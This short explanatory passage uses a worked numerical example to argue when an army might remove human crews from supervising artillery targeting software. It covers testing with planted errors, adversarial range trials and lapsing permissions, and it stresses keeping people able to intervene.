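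When a team's assessment results are unclear, the armed force should keep the person in the team as long as they have time to intervene, since it can remove them later but can't undo a wrongful attack. Where nobody could intervene in time, keeping a person changes little, so the decision to field the weapon has to rest on tests of the machine alone and on limits on its use.

Suppose an army logs 6,000 proposals from its artillery software over six months. Thirty are wrong, and the crews stop 18 of those while missing an acceptable number of valid targets. The team therefore makes 12 wrongful attacks, where the machine alone would have made at least 30. This is clear evidence against removing the crews in general.

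The army then looks only at open ground with no civilians nearby. There the software made 2,000 proposals, two of them wrong, and the crews stopped neither. Two errors are far too few to tell whether the crews are useless on open ground. Crews that normally stop three-quarters of such errors would miss both about 6% of the time.

To find out, the army could plant 50 wrong proposals among the real ones, with a safeguard to prevent any real attack. Planted errors tend to make crews more alert, so if they still stop only two or three of the 50, that is good evidence that they add little to catching errors. The army would then test the machine alone on a range, with an opposing force trying to fool it, and check the risk and sustainability results before removing anybody.

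Permission to operate without the crews should lapse when the software changes, when the enemy starts using a new kind of decoy, or when the front moves towards a village. The army will then need crews again, so it has to keep some in practice.
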